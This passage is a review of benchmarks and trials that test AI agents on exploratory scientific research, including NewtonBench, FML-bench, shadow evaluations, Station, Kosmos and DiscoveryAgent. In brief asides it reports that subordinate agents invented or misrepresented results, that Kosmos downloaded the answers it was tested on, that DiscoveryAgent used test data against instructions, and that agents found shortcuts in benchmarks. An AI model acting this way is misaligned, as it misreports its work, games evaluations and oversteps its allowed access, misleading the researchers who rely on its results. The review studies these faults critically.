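Here δ measures the distance between the submitted hypothesis and the true mechanism, and E is the average over possible runs. In one example, f* is an altered law of gravity. An experiment sets the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and the outcome is the force.

Before the agent starts, the designers fix the variables by choosing X and the instrument by choosing how the environment responds. They also choose H, which limits the kinds of explanation the agent can give, and f*, which is the answer. An agent that can set only masses and distances cannot find out that the force also depends on temperature. The droplet robot had the same limitation with room temperature.

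Yu and colleagues write that discovery "continually revises what to ask", while problem solving typically begins with a well-defined question. By that distinction, their formal statement describes a kind of problem solving.

### Five questions about a benchmark

Five questions help to show how much of exploratory research a benchmark covers:

- Who chose the question?
- Can the agent gather new data?
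- Can it change the instrument?
- Would a true finding that nobody anticipated earn credit?
- Must the agent tell a real effect from an artefact?

| Benchmark | Who chose the question? | New data? | Change the instrument? | Credit for an unanticipated finding? | Effect or artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | Designers | Yes, from a simulator | No | No | No, the standard data have no noise |
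| DiscoveryWorld | Designers | Yes, in a simulated world | No, it can only use the tools provided | Little | Hardly |
| FML-bench | Designers | Yes, by running programs | Partly, it can edit some of the code | Only if it raises the score | Partly, a hidden test set exposes overfitting |
| Autonomous Science Bench | Designers | Yes, but mostly measurements already on record | No | No | Hardly, the designers chose reliable data |
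| TruthInsightBench | Designers set a broad goal, the agent chooses its claims | No | No | Yes | Yes, for part of the score |

None of the five benchmarks fully combines collecting new data with credit for unanticipated findings. In the first four, agents can run experiments but have a set target. In TruthInsightBench, agents can report whatever they find, but only in data that someone else collected.

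### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known physical laws so that models cannot answer from memory. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In the easier tasks, the agent experiments on the law directly. In the others, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent has to work out the law's effect using some equations it is given. An answer is correct if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, even if its constants differ. A language model judges this, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time.

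GPT-5, released in 2025, had the best score in the original tests, with 75.9% overall and 40.3% in the hardest setting. Current frontier models would probably do better. Yu and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, with software that kept a record of the model's hypotheses and evidence. It scored 72.1% overall but only 16.7% in the hardest setting.

These scores also depend on clean data. When Zheng and colleagues added noise at a level of just 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12% to 16%.

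*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench as one of three tests, points out that the relevant variables are already known in every task. This gives the agent a large hint that Jocelyn Bell did not have when she saw the scruff on her charts.

Once the variables are fixed, the choice of measurements may not matter much. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) compared three ways of choosing measurements on medium-difficulty NewtonBench tasks. Two methods picked points where the model's competing hypotheses disagreed most, and the third picked points at random. With GPT-4.1 and a code interpreter, the random method recovered 11 of 24 laws and the others 10 each. With GPT-4.1-mini, it recovered 9 and the others 10 each. The models are old and the samples small, but the results suggest that NewtonBench mainly tests how well an agent turns data into an equation.

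Zheng and colleagues report one sign of poor exploration. Access to a code interpreter helped weak models but hurt strong ones, lowering Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 50.6% to 40.9% and GPT-5's from 75.9% to 73.3%. They suggest that the strong models used code to polish an early equation instead of looking for a better one. Part of their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer phrases such as "what if" and more such as "verify", an indirect measure of exploration. They call the evidence suggestive, not causal.

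Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 243 runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They found exploration errors, which meant exploring too few hypotheses or not following up relevant directions, in 16.9% of runs. Their record-keeping software reduced this only to 14.8%, although it cut failures to revise a belief from 15.7% to 9.5%.

NewtonBench has a second score, which measures how close an equation's predictions are to the truth:

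R = √(average of [log(1 + |prediction|) − log(1 + |truth|)]²)

If the true value is 99 and the prediction is 9, the difference in logarithms is about 2.3. But a prediction of −99 would score as perfect, because the formula ignores the sign. Mandve and Fernando found two submissions with wrong signs that still got very good scores. Another 14 submissions made no prediction at some points where the true law has a value, and the software left those points out. One of the 14 covered only 770 of 4,259 points.

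*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) instead describes scoring an agent on its forecasts of the results of experiments it has not seen. An agent can then score well even if its explanation takes an unfamiliar form, although the designers still choose what it must forecast.

### Simulated worlds

DiscoveryWorld gives agents more freedom. They move around a simulated world, observe it, form hypotheses and run experiments to solve 120 tasks on eight topics, including rocket science and the dating of ancient objects. The scoring software checks whether the agent completed the task, took relevant steps and found the explanation. The first scores date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. In *TruthInsightBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that such worlds leave out real datasets and real standards of evidence.

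A newer test, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), hides the question better. Its simulated room contains three movable balls and a grey tile. In one version, the room obeys ordinary physics and the tile has no effect. In each of 14 others, the designers changed one physical law. The normal room serves as a control, because an agent that reports a new law there has made a false discovery. However, the test includes only surprises that the designers thought of.

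### What search strategies do for a score

FML-bench covers research on machine learning. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, give agents 18 existing programs to improve, for example by making a model fairer or better at protecting private data. An agent proposes a change, the software runs it, and the agent sees the result. After 100 such steps, the agent's best program gets a final score on hidden test data:

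improvement = max(0, (final score − original score) / (best possible − worst possible))

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% gives 0.1. Zou and colleagues ran each of six agents three times on every task. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same editing tools, so that only their strategies differed.

The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of alternatives in four stages, had the highest average score, at 0.193. The simplest strategy, Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, averaged 0.192. One task, making a model forget chosen information, contributed more than a quarter of the AI Scientist's total.

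Zou and colleagues argue that an agent can take improvements one after another when many small changes help, but needs to keep several lines of work open when few do. They built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and branches out when progress stops. It averaged 0.208, the best score so far. This supports their idea, but they tested the agent on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea.

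They also recorded 12 measures of how each agent worked and compared them with the final improvement across 324 runs:

| Measure | Correlation with final improvement |
|---|---|
| Average of the best score so far, over the whole run | +0.784 |
| Step at which the first improvement came | −0.291 |
| Number of directions in which the code varied | −0.140 |
| Greatest distance from the original code | +0.115 |
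| Variety of solutions tried | +0.012 |
| Amount of text the model processed and produced | −0.005 |

The successful runs tended to improve early and to move slightly further from the original code, in fewer directions. Trying many kinds of solution made no difference.

Most of these relationships are weak. Distance from the original code explains only about 1% of the variation in final rank. With 12 measures, we would also expect at least one to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance in nearly half of such studies. The strongest relationship is partly automatic, since a run that ends with a high score has often had one for some time. The analysis also pools the tasks. Agents improve quickly and end with high scores on easy tasks, which would produce a correlation even if their strategies made no difference.

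We would also expect this result for variety from a benchmark with a single score. An agent that tries ten unusual approaches and learns something from each gets no more credit than one that improves the first program it thinks of. FML-bench can test whether broad search improves a chosen metric, but exploratory research may not yet have a metric to improve.

### Buying measurements from a recorded laboratory

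*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) uses published laboratory data to test how agents choose experiments. It has six tasks, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. For example, an agent might choose 384 enzyme variants to measure from a list of 20,000, in four batches, using earlier results to plan each later batch. In five tasks the measurements come from records of real experiments, and in the sixth they come from a computer model of such experiments.

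An agent has to pass two tests, or gates. For the discovery gate, it must find enough good designs among those it measures. For the learning gate, it must submit a program that ranks designs it could not measure. The ranking score gives more weight to the top places:

score = Σ [value of the design in place i / log₂(i + 1)] / the same sum for a perfect ranking

Suppose three designs are worth 3, 1 and 0 points. A perfect ranking scores 1. Swapping the first two gives (1 + 3/1.585) / (3 + 1/1.585), or about 0.80.

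GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, passing both the discovery gate and the learning gate in 13 of its 18 trials (72%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed both in 12 of 18 (67%). Across ten combinations of model and software, 51 of 180 trials succeeded. Of the 129 failures, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 missed only the learning gate, and 66 missed both.

These two gates separate skills that a single score would combine. In an enzyme trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked unseen variants very well and found 195 good ones, slightly more than the 190 required. But many were close relatives, so they covered only 142 families, fewer than the 175 the gate required.

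The campaign on magnetic alloys comes closest to rewarding exploration. The best alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel lie in two separate regions, and the scientific literature points to only one. An agent that searches only that region scores at most 0.25, below the 0.60 needed to pass. Nine of the 30 trials never reached the second region, and only five passed.

Even so, the designers knew the second region was there. They also chose what the original laboratory data would include, so an alloy with some other remarkable property would look like any other in the results. Wen and Liu plan to connect the benchmark to a working laboratory, which would let agents test designs that nobody has measured. To notice an unknown kind of effect, agents would also need some freedom to choose the measurements.

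### Scoring claims without an answer key

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the set answer. They took data from 40 studies published between 2018 and 2024, in ten fields, and gave agents a neutral research goal without the studies' conclusions or methods. The agents decide what to claim. A language model then checks each claim against 29 criteria, worth 100 points in all, and the score for a task is:

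score = 0.6 × best claim + 0.2 × second-best claim + bonuses − penalty for errors

An agent can earn up to 20 bonus points, 10 for reporting several sound claims and 10 for matching two findings from the original study. The scoring therefore still relies partly on an answer key, but an agent can get up to 90 points without matching it.

Yang and colleagues compared four agents, which averaged between 58.4 and 60.3 points. Claude Code had the highest average, but none was reliably better than another. All four used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode turned off, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The details are more useful:

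| What the criteria cover | Points available | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader trace the claim back to the data? | 45 | 78–81% |
| Does it survive changes in the data or method? | 15 | 9–14% |
| Did the agent test simpler explanations and possible artefacts? | 15 | 11–16% |
| Does it hold in independent data? | 10 | Under 1% |
| Is it new compared with earlier literature? | 10 | 83–87% |
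| Did the agent say what would disprove it? | 5 | 29–33% |

The agents could make and document new claims but rarely checked whether they were true. The result for independent data was near zero partly because some of the benchmark's tasks supply only one dataset.

Some tasks include results that are easy to misread. In one, measurements of how long electrons take to leave molecules show sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from the method used to fill the gaps between data points. An agent can check by trying another method or moving the points slightly. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task. The biologists Dunbar studied faced a similar choice whenever they got a strange result, because they had to decide whether it was real or came from their method.

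### Why unexpected findings are hard to score

Yang and colleagues object that most existing benchmarks give an agent little or no credit for discovering something the original study missed, because an answer key can't include a finding that nobody anticipated.

Experts could judge each claim instead, but the four agents reported 724 claims, which required about 21,000 separate judgements. At one minute each, a single comparison would take 350 hours, and checking a surprising claim properly may require a new experiment. Other researchers have asked scientists with unpublished papers to grade agents' work on the same questions, which is faster because these scientists already know the data.

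A grader must also decide whether a finding is new. Yang and colleagues compare claims only with literature from before the original study, but a model may have read that study during training. Novelty is also easy to achieve, as the agents' high scores for it suggest, since most datasets contain thousands of relationships that nobody thought worth reporting.

The biggest difficulty is that false findings are often surprising and new. Suppose agents make 1,000 surprising claims, of which 50 are true, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. The judge accepts 45 true claims and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted claims are false. Rewarding agents for Bayesian surprise would not solve this, since findings caused by faults in the data can also score highly.

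TruthInsightBench has this weakness too. A claim with typical marks for documentation and novelty gets about 44 points even if the agent has tested no other explanation, and it needs only 40 to count towards the bonus for several sound claims. The penalty applies when an agent's own results clearly contradict its claim, but an artefact such as the spikes would appear to support the claim. Yang and colleagues have not yet compared the automatic judge with human experts. They hope developers will use the scores to improve agents automatically, but this could teach agents to produce well-documented artefacts.

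### The case for fixed answers

Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid most of these problems. Anyone can repeat the test with the same scoring rule, so researchers can compare models released a year apart. These benchmarks are also cheap to run. Zheng and colleagues spent about $10,000 on all their NewtonBench experiments. The main comparison alone included more than 28,000 runs, so each run cost at most about 35 cents on average. GPT-6 Astra's 18 trials on Autonomous Science Bench cost $190. Wen and Liu estimate that a human expert would need 8 to 12 hours for each campaign.

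When benchmark designers know the answers, they can also look for ways a program could cheat. Wen and Liu checked whether a program could pass without making any measurements, or by choosing designs by their position in the catalogue. In the biosensor campaign, they found that counting mutations could rank some variants well, because the original scientists had already selected those variants with a model. They could find this shortcut only because they knew which variants were good, and they changed the test data to remove it.

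Benchmark designers still miss some shortcuts. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Siegel and Narayanan (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published results from the original code and data. Once agents had nearly mastered it, their behaviour revealed shortcuts and other flaws that would have been hard to anticipate with weaker agents. Siegel and Narayanan published a corrected version and a set of less familiar tasks. They could correct the benchmark because they knew the right answers, whereas a judge of open-ended claims might have accepted the shortcuts as good work.

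Benchmarks with fixed answers can also test whether an agent notices anomalies. Designers can hide an effect in the data, as they did in the simulated rooms, and see whether the agent reports it without being told what to look for. This test is objective and easy to run. Norris's trial with simulated discoveries in astronomical data had the same aim. But designers cannot hide an effect they have never imagined, so success would be good but incomplete evidence that an agent can explore.

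### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Einstein completed this theory, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, in November 1915.

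Passing the test would be strong evidence of original theoretical thinking, because general relativity required a new picture of gravity and not just a better fit to data. The test would also be fair in one respect, because the main ingredients were available. Einstein had published special relativity and reasoned that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain.

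The practical problems are considerable. One later textbook or misdated scan in the training data could give the answer away. The model would also have far less text to train on than current models do, so it might fail only because it had too little data. If people ask it to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they have already chosen a fruitful problem for it.

People testing the model could also choose the answer for it by accident. If the model produced 1,000 theories of gravity and physicists picked out general relativity, the physicists would have done part of the work using knowledge from after 1911. The model itself should have to choose the theory, for reasons available at the time. In the years before 1915, Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory that was also compatible with special relativity, but it got Mercury's orbit wrong.

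In this test, the model would have to judge whether an anomaly is real and what kind of explanation it needs, as explorers also do. Astronomers had discovered Neptune in 1846 because something was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and some expected an unseen planet to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit too. But the model works from existing observations and has no instrument to gather new data, so even a perfect result would be little evidence that it could make discoveries with new instruments.

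In the early 1910s, physicists knew that some unexplained radiation was making the air conduct electricity, and many thought it came from the ground. In 1912, Victor Hess took instruments up in a balloon to more than 5,000 metres and found that the radiation became stronger with height, which led to the discovery of cosmic rays. A model with the knowledge of 1911 might have proposed the flight, but the discovery still required someone to go up and take the measurements.

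## Trials of AI agents on open-ended research

Some researchers have given agents a broad question and plenty of time, then either had human experts judge the results or compared them with what experts had already found. Two such trials from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, experts rejected both papers the agents wrote. In the other, agents rediscovered nearly two-thirds of the main findings of three papers they had not seen.

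### Grading by the original authors

In 2025 the developers of AI Scientist-v2, the agent that searches a tree of alternatives, tested its papers by submitting three to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results are weak evidence. When two committees at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, reviewed the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI-generated papers are also cheap to produce. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, someone who submits ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not report the rejections.

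One proposed alternative is the "shadow evaluation", in which an agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and its authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data change in harmless ways.

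Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model credits, more credits for running experiments, a computer and web access. They had five days at first. Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth after the agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "weak reject". The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

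| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

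### Dropping good ideas and keeping bad ones

The agents' problems began when they had to decide which ideas to pursue. Agents in pilot runs had committed too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told the agents in the main trial not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agent working on personality traits planned to explore for about 42 hours and try three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on the alarm considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets in the first ten hours.

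The agents started with their boldest hypothesis, tested it on small datasets that were artificial or picked by hand, and dropped it when the test failed. This is a poor way to explore, because a small test often misses a real effect. If each experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops each idea after one failure will discard 70% of its correct ideas, starting with the most interesting. The biologists Dunbar recorded were much slower to drop a hypothesis, and usually blamed the method first.

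The second agent concluded from its failures that no alarm based on the model's internal workings would beat simpler ones. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". But he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent's results were therefore probably correct but too narrow to rule out ideas it had not tested.

Neither agent started over after settling on a direction. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the question to a new agent that had not seen the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

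The rules of the trial may have pushed the second agent towards a paper about a negative result, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. However, a human researcher with so much time and money left would probably have tried something else first.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which gave up attractive claims when the data did not support them. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught this each time.

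### A second model, and reasons for caution

To check whether the model or its supporting software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, so it had little left for a proper test of the one it chose. It did find a real dataset in which the data switched to a new distribution, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

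Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the second model reproduced nearly all the same failures. It certainly ran experiments that were too small and managed its budget badly. But trying too many hypotheses is a different failure from settling on one too soon. The study also includes no grade from the original authors for this paper.

Kirgis and colleagues list several other limitations:

- There were only five runs, two of them pilots, on two papers.
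- The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way.
- Other research questions might need less creativity, and much of AI development may consist of improving a known score.
- A better model or better supporting software might have succeeded. Anthropic had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of its strongest model, Fable 5, so they could not test it properly.
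- The agents knew that they were being evaluated.
- The researchers disagree about whether the failures show a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a belief.

They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Their doubts could have influenced which questions they chose and how they read the agents' logs. The doubts are less likely to explain the low grades, because the AI reviewers mostly rejected the papers too.

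### A small society of agents

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports much better results from Station, an environment in which six agents do research together. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. They choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers in a shared archive. Each agent acts once per "tick", and a run lasts 300 ticks. The agents have no web access or human help.

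Du and Chung were concerned about the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Without a score to aim at, agents may choose easy questions and then persuade themselves that these are important. Two additions to Station are meant to prevent this:

- **The Supervisor** is an agent that stops doing its own research and holds the others to their plans. Each agent proposes a direction and commits itself to it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor may not suggest topics, and it refuses nearly all requests to switch early.
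- **Meta Reflection** makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its work as an outside human expert would. For example, it might have to consider whether it has dismissed a whole method after one failed run. GPT-5.5 writes the review, whichever model the agent normally uses.

Three of Station's five tasks came from papers that ICLR had chosen for oral presentation. The agents received each paper's question and the materials for studying it, such as a trained neural network, but not its findings. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided those findings into 10 to 12 smaller ones. A finding counted as rediscovered only if the final report stated it and gave evidence for it. Du and Chung also gave the same tasks to Codex and to three versions of AI Scientist-v2, with at least as much time for experiments as Station's agents had.

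| Question | Findings to rediscover | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing program with no built-in model of the game make plans? | 11 | 76% | 6% | 6–19% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 12 | 70% | 33% | 32–37% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 10 | 42% | 7% | 0–11% |
| Average | | 63% | 15% | 14–21% |

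A language model did the grading. An author of the planning paper repeated 66 of its judgements without knowing which system had written each report, and agreed with 64 of them. Chung is also an author of that paper, so Station's developers knew one of the three subjects very well when they designed the test.

Some of the models' training data could include the planning paper, which came out in April 2025, since their training cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. But AI Scientist-v2 used the same models and found little, so exposure to the paper alone is unlikely to explain Station's lead.

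Station's agents were best at the first steps of a project. In the planning task, they recovered 99% of the findings about detecting plans inside the program, but only about 60% of those about changing the plans. In the language model task, they found all the basic structure but only 19% of its practical consequences. In the shadow evaluations, too, the experts liked the agents' first ideas but were disappointed by what the agents did with them.

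Station did worst on the third task, which gave the agents the most freedom because they had to train their own networks. The agents often tried to improve the networks' memory, which had a clear score, instead of explaining, as the original paper did, how networks represent and forget information.

### How much did the supervision help?

When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, the share of findings recovered in the planning task fell from 76% to 58%, and the average time an agent spent on one direction fell from 67 ticks to 55.5. The two mechanisms seem to help, but this test covers only three runs of one task and can't separate their effects.

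Even without either mechanism, Station recovered three times as many findings as the best version of AI Scientist-v2. Most of its advantage must come from something else, such as the mixture of models or the shared archive. Du and Chung did not test these separately.

They also report that agents deepened or checked their existing work after 72% of the 92 reflections. This is hard to attribute to the reflections without knowing how often agents do the same at other times.

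Longer runs didn't help much either. Station had recovered 61% of the findings after 100 ticks, and the remaining 200 added less than two percentage points. The checklist wouldn't show whether the agents spent that time on good questions outside it. But an author of the planning paper who rated 24 proposals outside the checklist gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and thought they concentrated on minor details.

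### What Station found that was new

The other two tasks had no original paper to match. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait through unrelated data. If a model that prefers cats writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists may come to prefer cats too. Developers often do this kind of training by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to the model, and the "rank" of this set determines how complex the addition can be.

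Station's agents found that the preference was passed on best at medium ranks. Human researchers had reported the same pattern, but only after the agents' training cutoff, which strongly suggests that the agents discovered it independently. A later study found that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate suited to each rank, so both groups' finding was specific to their settings and doesn't apply to subliminal learning in general.

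The agents then trained only the early layers of the second model. After ordinary training at a high rank, the model chose cats 4% of the time, slightly less than before training. Training only the early layers raised this to 30%. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with four other animals and saw the effect each time. They consider the result new.

The last task was to reduce errors in models that answer questions about images. The agents halved the output of one component in one model's last two layers, and its correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 other examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points, so the method does work. It closely resembles one that human researchers published at about the same time.

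Du and Chung selected these findings by reading the agents' reports and checking the most promising ones. The findings show that Station can produce a new result in a narrow area of AI research, but people still had to find it.

### Agents that analyse scientists' data

Other systems have worked with data from the natural and social sciences. Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, receives a dataset and a broad objective and runs for up to 12 hours. Many agents analyse the data and search the literature at the same time, and a shared record of their results helps the system choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run.

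They asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers behind them.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Scientific literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The interpretations matter most for discovery because they are claims about what Kosmos's results mean, but they were also the least reliable. Judging by the percentages, there were only 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the true accuracy rate could easily be from about 36% to 77%.

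Academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did research that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues also made a simpler estimate, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which gave about 707 hours, or 4.1 months of work. The time people would have needed to do the same work is a poor measure of exploration, because a scientist might have skipped most of those papers and analyses.

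Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos, an AI agent. Three reproduced findings that people had already made, two added support for existing findings, one was a new method of analysis, and one was a new finding about how nerve cells age. Kosmos's developers and their collaborators chose these highlights, so they show what Kosmos can do but not how often it produces such results.

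The version of Google's Co-Scientist that Mitchener and colleagues describe generates hypotheses through repeated cycles of reasoning but does not carry out or analyse experiments, so someone else must test its ideas. Du and Chung mention a 2026 extension that reportedly achieved autonomous discovery in a computational project.

### Keeping a scientist in charge

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compared the system of that name with several of these. DiscoveryAgent can work alone, but its developers designed it so that a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis before each round of research. In the first comparison, it worked alone, and the task was to classify variable stars from changes in their brightness. Each score is the average accuracy across seven types of star.

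| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | 86.2% |
| Kosmos | 85.1% |
| General coding agent, run repeatedly | 84.1% |
| Model using features chosen by experts | 83.6% |
| AutoDiscovery | 83.1% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 63.4% |

DiscoveryAgent's lead over Kosmos was not statistically significant. In the second comparison, the systems predicted how mutations change what a protein does. When a scientist chose the hypotheses, DiscoveryAgent's predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects. When it worked alone, the correlation was 0.53, the same as the best coding agent's. AutoDiscovery reached 0.31, and AI Scientist-v2 did worse than guessing. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos because it had downloaded the answers from the internet.

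Both tasks had a hidden test set and a single score, so the results are weak evidence of which system explores best. Even AI Scientist-v2, which came last among the systems in the first comparison, had written a paper good enough for a workshop.

DiscoveryAgent's three case studies were more open-ended. In one, an economist asked it to find something new and interesting in American census data. Over several rounds they narrowed the search to home insurance in Florida, where the median premium rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023. By 2023 the poorest quarter of insured homeowners spent 6.6% of their income on premiums, compared with 1.2% for the richest quarter. The result fits earlier national studies. The economist had to keep correcting the agent because it tried to explain what had caused the changes, which the data could not show.

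In another case, a biologist and DiscoveryAgent studied genes linked to autoimmune disease. After several hypotheses failed, the agent proposed looking at "relay genes", which are influenced by many other genes and also influence many others. These were linked to autoimmune disease more often than other genes. The failures led to a new idea, which rarely happened in the shadow evaluations. But a scientist chose each step, so we can't tell how much of the credit belongs to the agent.

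Queen and colleagues also built an auditing agent that searches a project's records for mistakes. They planted errors in a research report and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who could use the auditing agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while the four with only the report and code found 0.25. The auditing agent also found that DiscoveryAgent had once downloaded test data against instructions, and the researchers went back to an earlier stage and repeated the work.

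### Do newer models do better?

The shadow evaluations and Station used models that are no longer the best available. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on the index.

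In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent with that preference has little reason to start again, so these faults could produce the same behaviour that Kirgis and colleagues saw in an older model. However, the best model's average of 82% suggests that its work is often fairly close to a professional's. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, which also decided what was good enough.

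### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Who or what judged the work? | What counted as success? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | The original authors | A paper worth accepting at a top conference |
| Station's first three tasks | A language model, with an expert checking a sample | Rediscovering known findings |
| Kosmos | Scientists | Accurate statements, and findings that collaborators valued |
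| DiscoveryAgent's comparisons | Hidden test data | Accurate predictions |
| Epoch's test | Epoch | Work as good as an employee's |

The model is probably not the main reason Station did so much better than the agents in the shadow evaluations, since two of Station's six agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The supporting software may matter more. Station forbids agents to change direction early, which counters their tendency to drop an ambitious idea after one small test. The rule might make an agent more likely to persist with a bad idea, but four other agents are doing their own research at the same time.

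The standards of success also differ so much that both results could be right. A Station report that recovers eight of a paper's eleven findings may still be badly argued or miss the point, and the paper's authors might reject it. An agent in a shadow evaluation could have recovered several of the authors' findings and still received a 2 out of 6. Neither team applied the other's standard. Having the researchers behind Station's three source papers grade its reports as conference submissions would be a simple way to find out how much of the disagreement is real.

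The questions were different too. Station's agents studied networks known to contain something worth finding, because each subject already had a successful paper. The alarm task required an invention, and the agent had no guarantee that its approach could work. Real exploration is more like the alarm task in this respect.

The trials' findings are more alike than their headlines suggest. Agents can now do the technical work of a computational research project, and their first ideas are often sensible. They are much worse at judging which results deserve more work, an ability that games and plot-reading tests hardly measure. Station's results suggest that better organisation can partly make up for this weakness.

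### Exploring without a new instrument

Nearly all of these trials used computation or existing data, so they provide very little evidence about discoveries that depend on new physical instruments. Even in one of its successes, Kosmos was limited by the data it was given. It received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice whose body temperature had fallen, and was asked why the cold protected them from injury. Like the scientists who had collected the data, it concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out the possibility that the brain was making new ones. But settling the question would have required measuring how quickly the chemicals were being made and used. Kosmos had only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and could not take new measurements.

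Research on neural networks is a partial exception, because an agent can record every number inside a network and change any of them. Station's agents built probes, small programs that look for a particular concept in a network's internal activity. A probe is a kind of instrument, and an agent can make a new one in minutes, but the agent still has to decide what to look for. In the planning task, the rival systems chose unsuitable targets for their probes early on, and almost everything they could have discovered about the program's plans depended on that choice.

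## What the exploratory share implies for forecasts of automated research

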